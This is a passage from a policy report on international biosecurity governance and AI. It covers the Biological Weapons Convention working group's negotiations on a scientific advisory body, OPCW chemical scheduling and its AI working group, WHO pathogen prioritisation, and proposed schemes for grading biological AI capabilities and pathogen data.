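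The Working Group got 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, and the conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the December 2025 session ended without a final report, so the Group added a session in February 2026, using days it had planned for August.

### The designs on the table

A scientific body open to all members would have legitimacy because no government would be left out. But with more than 180 members it would be too large to write anything difficult, and some governments would probably send diplomats instead of scientists. A small group of selected experts could work faster and in more depth, but most countries would have no expert in it. By 2023 the leading idea was a hybrid of the two, which the October 2025 draft describes in detail.

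| Body | Members | Regular meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each member state that nominates one | Four days a year | Broad annual review of the assigned topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts, whom the Review Conference picks from governments' nominees | Two three-day meetings a year | Annual report with findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, who may come from outside the two standing bodies | As needed | Report on one technical question |

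All members would serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Reporting Committee's experts could come from universities, the biological industry, and defence and military organisations. The draft calls for qualifications in the sciences relevant to the Convention, so the committee should have much more biological expertise than the UN Panel, where only one member has a background in medicine and none has one in virology. The committee could advise governments but not make decisions for them.

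Each body would adopt its reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". A 25-member committee could therefore report that most members saw little uplift from current AI models, and also give the reasons three virologists disagreed. The UN Panel's founding resolution has no such rule. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that speakers at an August 2026 side event on designing the mechanism said openly recording dissent is often more useful than agreement. One body they discussed was the 25-member scientific board that serves the chemical weapons treaty.

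Once governments had accepted the hybrid, they argued about how much influence each half should have. According to an unofficial automatic transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, from 18 August 2026, Iran asked that the Reporting Committee send its report to the open Review Group, which would then write the advice to the Review Conference. This would give every government's nominee a say before any advice went out. Russia thought the existing text already covered reporting and did not want to burden the smaller group with more reports.

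Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and the United States wanted a report every year to the members' annual meeting. The British delegate said that holding five annual reports for a Review Conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. She was right, at least about AI, because a report written in 2028 and held until 2032 would describe models no one still used. The next day a small group led by Pakistan found a compromise: the Review Group would report to members every year, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

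Negotiators also disagreed about how to keep the experts independent. In February, some wanted a government to be able to replace its own expert if that person had to leave. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) notes that this made the experts look like representatives of governments. Under the text negotiators accepted in August, members choose a replacement together at an informal meeting. Negotiators did not settle what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest.

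The sharpest dispute about membership was over Niger's proposal that it should reflect "equitable geographical representation". South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand, Iran and China supported that wording or something close to it. The United States wanted no reference to geography or gender. Asked whether the United States could join the consensus, its delegate said, "regrettably, we cannot", and gave no reason. On the last day Uganda's delegate said that his country has many disease outbreaks, and that he would be shocked if people discussed them without anyone from there. His point concerns expertise as well as fairness, since doctors who treat rare diseases know things that laboratory scientists elsewhere do not.

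### The Trieste exercise

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies, worked with the US National Academies to test the hybrid design before diplomats had finished drafting it. They simulated the proposed body, with AI as its subject. The simulation is the closest thing to an experiment on how such a body would handle AI and biology.

The simulation followed the two-stage design. On 14 November 2023 the organisers held an online meeting in the format of the open body, which was supposed to narrow down the questions. A smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024 to play the selected committee. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) records that the organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries, covering all five UN regional groups, and 20 online observers. Scientists from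 Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland and the United States served as vice-chairs. One of the two rapporteurs came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran, and an American from a US national laboratory acted as the body's science adviser.

The meeting began with three briefings:

- Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg explained how AI bears on the Convention and said that few countries regulated it.
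- Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria showed how South Africans use AI to monitor pests and manage disease.
- Nicole Wheeler, then at the University of Birmingham and later one of the writers of the *International AI Safety Report*, described what chatbots and biological design tools could and could not do.

After a general discussion, the participants split into two groups. Each considered how AI could help or harm security and international cooperation in biotechnology. The groups reconvened to compare answers, then reviewed and accepted a draft report.

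The participants agreed that chatbots and biological design tools were highly relevant to the Convention, and that AI-assisted protein design was immediately relevant. They suggested that a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists study it further. They also wanted AI to be a standing item on the future body's agenda, and a primer to explain the tools to diplomats. They noted that AI produces designs and text, not physical weapons, and that no one had reported a concrete attempt to make a weapon with AI. They also warned that too much attention to AI could distract governments from older threats that are easier to carry out.

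Participants argued both that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share and that it could widen the gap. According to the report, the hopeful argument left out the cost of adopting and maintaining the tools.

The exercise produced a sensible list of things to study. It did not estimate how much AI helps a novice or propose which requests a model should refuse, and the participants did not try to write recommendations. The organisers had held the online meeting to focus the questions, but the smaller meeting raised many of the same issues. The organisers took the repetition as a sign of how broad the subject is. It could equally mean that a two-stage body will spend much of its time discussing the same issues twice.

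The whole process took about five months. That would be very fast for a UN body, but Anthropic and OpenAI now release several models in about that time. An earlier version of the report, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, appears to date from April 2024, about six weeks after the Trieste meeting. Some of the report's content is now out of date. In 2024 the participants listed as a limitation that protein design tools did not scale up to systems as complex as viruses. When Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the Working Group, opened the August 2026 session, he cited recent reports of people using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The scientists in Trieste had warned that AI's limits might loosen over time, but a real body that gave the same advice in 2024 would have had to revise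 it by August 2026, when members had not yet agreed to create one.

The organisers judged their simulation a success and gave much of the credit to the two academy networks, as neutral convenors of experts from around the world. The real body would not have that advantage, because governments would nominate its members. In Trieste an Iranian and an American could work on the same report because neither had instructions from their government. The meeting was by invitation, and its rules barred attributing remarks to individuals. No government stood to lose money, trade or reputation from anything in the report. The exercise shows that scientists from rival countries can write a competent report on AI and biology in a few months, but not whether governments would nominate such people, let them choose AI as a topic, or read the result.

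### One objection at a time

The Working Group's mandate requires it to work by consensus and to adopt its final report the same way. Meyer often describes consensus as a solution nobody likes but everyone can live with. The Group's August 2026 session illustrates how the rule works in practice.

Meyer highlights draft text in green once delegations have agreed to it in a formal meeting and in yellow if they have agreed to it only in informal talks. Even green text is provisional until members agree on the whole document. Richard Guthrie, who has covered these meetings for 20 years, writes in CBW Events' daily reports, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), that when Meyer tried to turn yellow text green on 17 August, a delegation objected to the first paragraph and others followed. Meyer asked why governments sent people to informal talks if they were going to take back what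 they had agreed there. He ended the day early and told delegates to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

A day later, the delegates discussed a sentence that would let the Review Conference draw up a list of up to ten replacement experts. Russia's delegate did not object to the sentence itself, but said he would accept it only when other delegations accepted a yellow paragraph elsewhere in the document. He gave the same answer on several other points. This tactic would be only a nuisance under majority voting, but under the consensus rule it can hold up a minor point about a scientific committee for as long as a dispute about something else lasts.

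The rule also favours large delegations. On 19 August Meyer moved the hard questions into small groups that met at the same time, and some governments had only one person in Geneva. On the last afternoon, according to a United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate said she was seeing one compromise for the first time because a small delegation could not be in every room. Australia accepted the text later that afternoon, but a poorer country with less support from its capital might have had to choose between blocking it and accepting it unread.

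By the end of the week, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, but the rest contains most of what governments disagree about.

### What still blocks agreement

Members disagree about whether the new institutions must also decide everything by consensus. In several places, the words "by consensus" remain in square brackets, which mark text that members have not agreed. Russia has been the most insistent on consensus, and on the last day it asked for brackets around a whole paragraph on the scientific body because the paragraph was linked to the consensus principle. The rule would matter less for the experts, who could record minority views, but a great deal for the governments that set their work. In the October 2025 draft, the Review Conference chooses the body's broad themes by consensus, so one state could keep AI off the list for five years.

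The temporary working groups have a similar weakness. The October draft would create them by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline, and would use the same procedure to approve their experts. A single written objection at either step could therefore block the group on AI and protein design that the scientists in Trieste wanted.

Members also disagree about what their annual meeting should be allowed to do. If it could assign topics and settle problems, the scientific body could respond to events within a year instead of waiting up to five years for the Review Conference. Meyer kept this question and the consensus question out of the formal meetings in August because members were so far apart.

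The oldest disagreement is about trade. Some importing countries want a way to challenge exporters that refuse to sell them biological equipment, and they object to sanctions, which they call "unilateral coercive measures". Exporting countries insist on their sovereign right to refuse a sale that might help someone build a weapon. India and Norway led the talks on this in August, and delegations agreed on one paragraph, mostly by recalling what earlier Review Conferences had accepted.

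A newer dispute is over who may pay into the fund for international cooperation. Almost everyone wants it to accept contributions from non-member donors such as the EU, but the United States objected. Guthrie wrote that the US concerns were unclear and seemed to reflect a change of national policy. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute by itself if the EU could not pay into the fund.

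The disputes about trade and money have little to do with science, but they hold up the scientific body because members see it and the cooperation mechanism as a pair. Members have even reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other. The link is understandable, since many developing countries fear that a body studying dangerous biology will mainly produce reasons to deny them technology, and they want something in return. But it also lets a government with no objection to scientific advice block the body to win a concession on sanctions.

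Russia and Iran have objected most often in recent sessions, but other countries were also obstacles in August. Besides its positions on geography, gender and donors, the United States wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that China promotes. China replied that it had already softened its wording as far as it could.

### The American offer of AI verification

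In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and pioneer an AI verification system for it. The offer was a surprise because the United States had ended the last verification talks. It also raised the possibility that AI, besides threatening the Convention, could help it.

Eleven months later, the visible follow-up at the Working Group was modest. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a 90-minute lunchtime event on AI tools in its programme for the August 2026 session. The United States organised the event with Germany. The speakers were to cover practical ways AI could soon modernise the Convention's work, and longer-term uses for when models are "more mature" and useful data are easier to get. The description does not mention verification. In the negotiations that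 week, the United States questioned the wording on legally binding measures. Before the session opened, Iran had submitted the only working paper, on attacks on medical and biological facilities.

The main problem with using AI to monitor the Convention is a lack of data, since the Convention collects only incomplete declarations from governments and nothing from inspectors. The scientists in Trieste thought AI could summarise the declarations and pick out suspicious patterns in purchases or publications. But they doubted that such monitoring could determine intent, which separates a lawful laboratory from a weapons programme under the Convention.

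Narrower uses look more promising. Researchers in Hamburg are developing an AI model to detect when the bacterial strain in an industrial plant differs from the one that should be there, which could mean that someone has switched to a strain that makes a harmful agent. UNIDIR describes the work as early-stage. Using the model would also require access to the plant, which governments would have to negotiate first.

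The Working Group's draft would create a new group, open to all members, to work on verification. The group could consider on-site visits, mandatory declarations and a permanent organisation. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. An AI verification system that depends on those talks is therefore unlikely to exist before the early 2030s. The United States could test tools with willing partners in the meantime, although the countries that volunteer are the ones whose compliance raises the least concern.

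### What the Tenth Review Conference could decide

After August, the Working Group had one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its mandate ran out. At their annual meeting the following week, members were to choose the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027.

If the Group agrees on a report, the Review Conference could create the scientific body, appoint its members, set its first themes and pay for its staff. Meyer told delegates in August that they might need to find ways for the conference to put decisions into effect at once, because starting another process could delay results until 2032. The first appointments would be awkward to arrange. Under a plan that was gaining support in February, the body's chair would draw up the list of committee members for the conference to adopt, but the body would have no chair until the conference had created it. Many delegations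 also want the committee's members to come from the Review Group, which would not exist yet. Guthrie thinks the first round of appointments needs a one-off arrangement. That seems the obvious solution, but every government would have to accept another text.

Even then, advice would take time. Under the October 2025 draft, the Review Group would meet within 90 days of the conference and the Reporting Committee twice after that. If the conference is in late 2027, the first annual report could come in about December 2028. Whether it would cover AI would depend on the themes. By comparison, the UN Panel published its first report less than four months after its first meeting, and Anthropic rewrote its biology safeguards in weeks.

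Bencini told delegates that the whole process would risk "imploding" if the December session also failed. He expected that they would not repeat the work and would be back where they were in 2021. The Review Conference would still have the power to adopt the scientific body, but the same governments would be deciding under the same rule, and Guthrie doubts that many would pay for four more years of talks.

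Some delegates have begun to talk privately about using the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so a scientific body under it would not need a matching mechanism for cooperation. But the body would have a narrower scope. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so its scientists would mostly help investigate alleged attacks. They might advise on whether an outbreak was deliberate, but they would have a weaker case for studying what a novice can learn from an AI model.

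Governments can also hear from experts without any new body. On 20 August, before the day's formal meeting, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance held a briefing for members with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The briefing was scheduled for 45 minutes and included a moderated discussion of how governments might respond. But three of the four speakers worked for organisations that build AI models, and no one was responsible for checking their answers.

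## How existing bodies list dangerous chemicals and pathogens

The Biological Weapons Convention has no list of forbidden organisms, but two international bodies do list hazards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, keeps lists of chemicals that governments must declare. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, ranks the pathogens most likely to cause epidemics. Both had to decide what belonged on a list and then get governments or scientists around the world to accept it. A body advising on the hazard boundary would have to do roughly the same.

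### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body*, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them:

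- Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin, and close relatives of them, that have few or no peaceful uses. A country may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. One is phosgene, a First World War weapon that factories now use to make plastics.

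The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention determine what governments must declare and how closely inspectors check it. The ban also covers unscheduled chemicals, because the treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm people.

On 14 February 2026, five European governments announced that they had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. They wrote to the OPCW's Director-General, who replied on 2 March, 16 days after the announcement. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), he explained that such a use falls under the Chemical Weapons Convention whether the poison comes from an animal or a laboratory, and that governments could also take it up under the Biological Weapons Convention. He did not need to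 check a list to reach this answer, but it was only a legal opinion, and he left any action to the member states.

A schedule entry cannot reflect that the same substance is sometimes legal in one setting and illegal in another. Police may use riot control agents such as CS, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. The OPCW has confirmed CS in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine.

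The OPCW also inspects plants that make chemicals outside the schedules, because some of these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones. Of its 200 industry inspections in 2025, which covered 39 countries, 130 were at such plants and 70 were at facilities that handle scheduled chemicals.

### How Novichok was added

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter fell critically ill in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed that the poison was a Novichok, one of a class of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, this was years before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, but no Novichok was on the treaty's schedules at the time of the poisoning. Western governments blamed Russian intelligence, and Russia denied it.

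Only a member state can propose a change to the schedules. The Director-General has 60 days to assess the consequences, and the 41-member Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend for or against it. If the Council is in favour and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the next conference of all members, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members.

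The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018, as the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records. Russia objected at first, and TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that it relented only after making its own proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, adding five families of chemicals. Chemistry World reported that these were the first additions since 1997. They took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research.

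| Step | Date | Months since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | 0 |
| Joint proposal submitted | 16 October 2018 | 7 |
| Conference adopts both proposals | 27 November 2019 | Nearly 21 |
| New entries take effect | 7 June 2020 | 27 |

Russia's objection caused only part of the delay. If nobody had objected and every step had taken the full time allowed, the change would have taken effect in about October 2019, 19 months after the attack. The rest of the procedure gives governments time to check the science and change their laws, which is reasonable for a treaty that binds chemical companies in 193 countries. But AI advanced a great deal in the same period. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018 and announced GPT-3, which was more than a thousand times larger, in May 2020.

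Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, told the conference that the update "demonstrates the adaptability of the convention to changing threats", according to Business Recorder's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first*. That description is generous, since the members had added chemicals only once in 22 years, and the best-known ones they added were older than the treaty.

Still, OPCW members did agree, and Russia, which others blamed for the attack, joined the consensus. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have not reached a comparable agreement in their current talks. One difference is probably that the OPCW can decide by a two-thirds vote. Russia could delay the proposal but not veto it, so it had a reason to bargain for additions of its own. But members failed to reach consensus on the OPCW's budget the same day, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the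 general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019).

The general ban already made it illegal to poison someone with a Novichok before the chemicals were listed. The listing added a duty to declare them and to accept the strictest level of inspection. These routine checks did not apply until 27 months after the attack.

The OPCW also had to publish what it had listed, because governments and companies can't declare chemicals they can't identify. In December 2019 it issued a *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*. The poison was already notorious by then. An expert body that listed a biological danger before anyone had used it would have a harder choice, because the list itself might be an information hazard.

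### The OPCW's working group on AI

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board consists of 25 experts, whom the Director-General appoints from governments' nominees. The Board follows new science in broad terms. When a subject needs more depth, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group of Board members and outside specialists, often for two years, according to Hotchkiss and Clapham. Neither the Board nor its working groups can add a chemical to the schedules. They advise the Director-General, and a member state would have to propose any addition based on their advice.

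The Board has followed AI for longer than most international bodies. In 2012 it noted the growth of shared chemical databases, and its 2018 report to the treaty's review conference included a section on AI and related methods. It later recommended a working group on AI, which the Director-General announced in July 2024. The group worked from 1 January to 31 December 2025 and had 15 members from 14 countries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the consulting firm Accenture chaired it, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was vice-chair.

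Its job was to identify the benefits and risks of AI for the treaty. The members looked at six areas, including software that plans how to make a chemical, automated laboratories and the analysis of sensor data. They met in person three times, held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year, and heard 26 presentations. The United States and the EU paid for the work and China hosted one of the meetings in Shanghai, making the group one of the few bodies working on AI to have had support from both the United States and China.

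The group's 120-page final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), makes 16 recommendations, which the members agreed by consensus. They concluded that AI is already speeding up chemical design and planning, and that the same tools could reduce the expertise and time a person would need to design a toxic chemical. They paid particular attention to automated laboratories, including cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines at a distant site do the physical work. The group cites a count by RAND, an American research organisation, of 15 organisations that run such laboratories. Authorities that look for weapons programmes by tracking purchases of chemicals and equipment would get only a partial picture of a cloud laboratory's customers.

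Seven of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process governments' declarations, analyse chemical samples, train inspectors and run a secure chatbot for staff. The group told the organisation to hire data scientists and software engineers to fill gaps in its expertise. The recommendations on misuse are more relevant to the hazard boundary. The group wants the OPCW to keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and to tell those companies about the treaty. It also wants a list of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could use.

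When the organisation with the best-known list of dangerous chemicals asked experts about AI, they proposed keeping track of companies and behaviour and did not ask it to lengthen the list.

The group also wrote that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The OPCW could contribute to standards for chemical AI tools and join discussions elsewhere, but it could not tell a developer what to withhold. The group's independence from the industry is somewhat questionable, because one member works for Google DeepMind and another for Chemical.AI, which sells the kind of synthesis-planning software that the recommendations cover. Their knowledge was surely useful, but they were helping to decide how closely an international agency should monitor their employers' market.

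The report appeared 20 months after the Director-General announced the group. On 10 March 2026 the Board, whose next session was due that May, still had to formally adopt it, and the Director-General then had to endorse it. Arias had already put it on the OPCW's website so that governments could read it. That was sensible, because reports on AI go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models the group used to help write the report, was no longer among the company's newest by the end of 2026.

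The OPCW has begun to build up expertise where chemistry and biology overlap. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany's deputy representative welcomed new posts for an AI adviser and a biochemistry adviser. In October 2026 Britain supported a draft decision to set up a network of laboratories for analysing toxins from living things, according to the British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. The network would help with toxins such as ricin, which is already on Schedule 1, but not with viruses or bacteria, which the chemical treaty does not cover.

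### WHO's priority pathogens

WHO first drew up a list of priority pathogens in response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in the mid-2010s. It updated the list in 2018 and not again until 2024, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO consults scientists over pathogens with pandemic potential* and WHO's own publications. The Covid-19 global emergency began and ended between those two updates.

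The latest revision began in November 2022, and WHO published the result, *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), on 30 July 2024. More than 200 scientists from over 50 countries assessed 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria. First, a separate expert group for each family used a standard method to decide whether the family contained any pathogen that could cause an international health emergency. If it did, the group proposed some members of the family as representatives for researchers to study. The heads of the groups then led discussions in a single advisory committee, which compared the families and could adjust the recommendations.

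According to CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine development, the experts considered how each pathogen spreads, how severe the disease is, and whether tests, vaccines and treatments exist. They often had little data, and WHO reported gaps in the evidence on transmission, severity and infections that pass from animals to people. WHO argued that the similar results from different groups supported the method, but this support is limited because the groups all followed the same instructions and could have overlooked the same things.

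The most useful change in 2024 was the focus on whole families of pathogens. Malik Peiris, a virologist at the University of Hong Kong who worked on the coronavirus group, noted that no human vaccine for any coronavirus was available before Covid-19. He said in Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn* that developing a vaccine for one member of a family would better prepare scientists for the others. A list of individual viruses can miss a new relative of a known one, but research on the family may still help. The OPCW's members took a similar approach when they added families of nerve agents to Schedule 1.

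WHO's list is meant to guide research funding, not to identify potential weapons. The criteria for these purposes overlap only partly. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so it is unlikely to cause a pandemic, but governments have developed it as a weapon. A virus may need urgent vaccine research but be of little use to an attacker because its spread could not be controlled. WHO's process also weighed social and economic effects and fairness of access to treatments, according to The Indian Practitioner's *WHO to identify pathogens that could cause future outbreaks and pandemics*. Those are good reasons to fund a vaccine, but they are of little help in deciding what a chatbot should refuse to discuss.

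WHO publishes its list because it wants more scientists to work on these pathogens, including in countries with few virologists. If AI developers blocked questions about every pathogen on the list, they would withhold help from the research WHO is trying to encourage.

### WHO's advice on dual-use research

WHO handles misuse separately, through a technical advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences and dual-use research. The group advises WHO on reducing the risk that someone will misuse legitimate biology, whether through accident, carelessness or intent. It starts from WHO's 2022 framework, which sets out what governments, research funders, laboratories and publishers can each do, such as reviewing risky projects before they begin.

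This comes closer to the hazard boundary than the pathogen list because it covers the purpose and conduct of research as well as the organism. But it relies on people who can see the research. A university committee can ask a scientist about the project, laboratory and staff, and follow up months later, whereas a model usually has only the text of a conversation. WHO's group also has no power over laboratories or AI companies, so its advice works only where a government or institution adopts it.

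### Why lists fit AI poorly

The chemical schedules work partly because chemicals are physical, so governments can weigh them, declare where they are and let inspectors count them. An AI model has no stockpile to inspect, and it would contribute to an attack by providing an explanation, a design or a correction. How dangerous that help is depends on what the person already knows.

The OPCW's working group explained that making a chemical weapon in secret has always been difficult because it takes practical experience with troubleshooting and scaling up, as well as materials and equipment. AI tools can now do some of the planning that used to depend on that experience, and this ability isn't specific to any one chemical. In biology, too, advice on why a laboratory procedure keeps failing may be much the same whether the organism is harmless or dangerous.

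A filter based on agent names would block a nurse's question about the symptoms of ricin poisoning and a historian's question about the Salisbury poisonings, but it would allow harmful technical help that never mentioned a listed agent. Adding more names would catch more of that help but also block more legitimate questions.

Lists do even worse with new hazards. According to the OPCW group, thousands of chemicals related to known weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside the current controls. The group cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a commercial drug-discovery model to select for toxicity instead of against it. The model proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some related to known weapons. These were only predictions, and turning a design into a weapon would take much more work. But governments took nearly 21 months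 to agree on five families of chemicals, so they cannot list hazards as fast as a model can propose them.

The group suggested that the OPCW use AI in the same way, to find dangerous chemicals and gaps in the schedules before anyone exploits them. This could help inspectors and laboratories prepare. A similar search in biology would be much riskier because it would produce a list of new threats that somebody would have to keep secret.

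Even so, lists have advantages over vaguer rules. Governments can negotiate them item by item, legitimate users can look up whether a rule affects them, and outsiders can check whether two companies are applying the same rule. A short agreed list could also define most of the known weapons covered by a threshold like Anthropic's CB-1, but no list can name in advance the novel weapons that CB-2 covers.

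The chemical treaty's combination of a broad ban and a narrower list is probably the better model for AI. Developers could share a list of agents that always trigger a closer look, and apply a general rule about dangerous help to everything else. They already do something like this when they train classifiers on written principles. But applying the general rule requires someone to judge the facts, and a developer has to do that in seconds, while the OPCW can send inspectors, collect samples and ask governments for explanations.

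The general rule would have to describe abilities, such as how much a model helps and with which stage of the work. Some researchers have proposed grading biological data and model capabilities for this purpose. A register of abilities would need revising far more often than a list of chemicals. Sarin is as dangerous now as it was in 1997, but the limits of protein design tools that the scientists in Trieste described in 2024 were out of date by August 2026.

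## Grading biological data and AI capabilities, and what must stay secret

Two overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at American universities, have published schemes for grading the risks of biological AI models. Some of these models are designed much like chatbots but learn from DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text. One scheme lists the abilities that would make such a model dangerous, and the other sorts data into levels by how much it could help a model gain them. Neither specifies exactly where restrictions should begin, which an expert body on the hazard boundary would have to do.

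### A list of dangerous abilities

The list comes from *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, published in PLOS Computational Biology in May 2025. The eight authors all worked in the United States, at Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Fordham and Carnegie Mellon, and none listed an AI company as an employer. They include a legal scholar, chemical engineers and specialists in health security.

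*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* takes its categories from existing rules on laboratory research. American scientists and officials have argued for two decades about which experiments need a risk review before they begin, and a 2024 US government policy lists the outcomes that worry them. The paper's table pairs 13 of these outcomes with examples of what an AI model would have to do to help bring them about. Nine are in a general category, which includes making a pathogen more harmful or harder to detect. The other four concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

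Using these categories avoided restarting the argument. But they describe laboratory experiments, so they are of little use for AI until someone works out how to measure the corresponding ability in a model.

Pannu and colleagues chose abilities rather than a list of pathogens for much the same reasons that chemical schedules fit AI poorly. Modern biotechnology combines parts of different organisms, so a dangerous product may not match any name on a list. They also warn that a list can make people less watchful for new risks. They would still use lists to control physical samples, for example through export rules.

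They rank the four pandemic outcomes highest. A toxin can kill many people but does not spread between them, while a transmissible pathogen can reach people far from the original release. They acknowledge that this differs from traditional biosafety practice, which pays more attention to common, less severe accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes the case for the traditional concern. It predicts that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and staff at under-resourced laboratories, and that accidents will increase with the amount of work.

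The ranking still seems right for deciding what to test first, since testing is slow and there are few specialists. It also covers the worst accidents, because a pandemic that began with a laboratory leak would fall in the top group. Pannu and colleagues did not propose it as a guide to how a country should spend its whole biosafety budget, and it would be a poor one.

### Where a threshold should go

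The list's biggest gap is that it does not specify how much of an ability is too much. Pannu and colleagues call their categories generic and leave it to governments and developers to turn them into tests, with thresholds and responses fixed in advance. They quote early company thresholds as examples, including one from Anthropic based on a 25% gain in accuracy on a set of questions related to biological weapons, compared with using Google alone.

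The US government had tried a simpler threshold. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ computing operations. The threshold was easy to check, but it measured the computing used in training, not what a model could do. By the time the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, developers had built genome models above the threshold.

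Measuring ability directly is much harder for these models than for chatbots. A model that only outputs DNA can't answer exam questions, so testers have to use computational tasks. Even a good score may mean little, because the only sure way to learn whether a designed virus works is to make it, which could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests that measure the same ability on something harmless. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures.

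Critics can reasonably ask why anyone should restrict abilities that nobody has measured. According to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, responded to an earlier proposal from several of the same authors by saying that governments "absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" before they regulate biological models. The 2025 list partly addresses her objection because it is a plan for measuring these abilities. Pannu and colleagues write that it would be extremely informative to learn that the vast majority of models cannot meaningfully do any of these things. In 2025, they counted only one ability on their list as fully demonstrated.

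Testing one model at a time could also miss risks that come from combinations. A chatbot might help an inexperienced user operate a specialised biological model, and an automated laboratory might then carry out the work. *From capability uplift to capability governance* therefore proposes assessing data, models and tools together. This is sound advice, but it makes a threshold even harder to write, because a model judged safe this year could become part of a dangerous system next year without changing.

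### Five levels for data

The second scheme applies restrictions earlier. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose grading data before AI developers can train on it. Three of the nine authors, including Pannu, also worked on the list of abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing power and coding skill are now widely available, while good biological data is still expensive and takes expertise to produce. They want to act before publication because data that has spread across the internet can't be recalled.

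Their five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) have names that resemble the safety levels of laboratories, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main conditions for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing covered by the levels below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
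| BDL-2 | Traits of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use, in a secure computing system |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses from pandemic-prone families worse than their known natural forms | Advance screening of the user, in a secure system with further checks |

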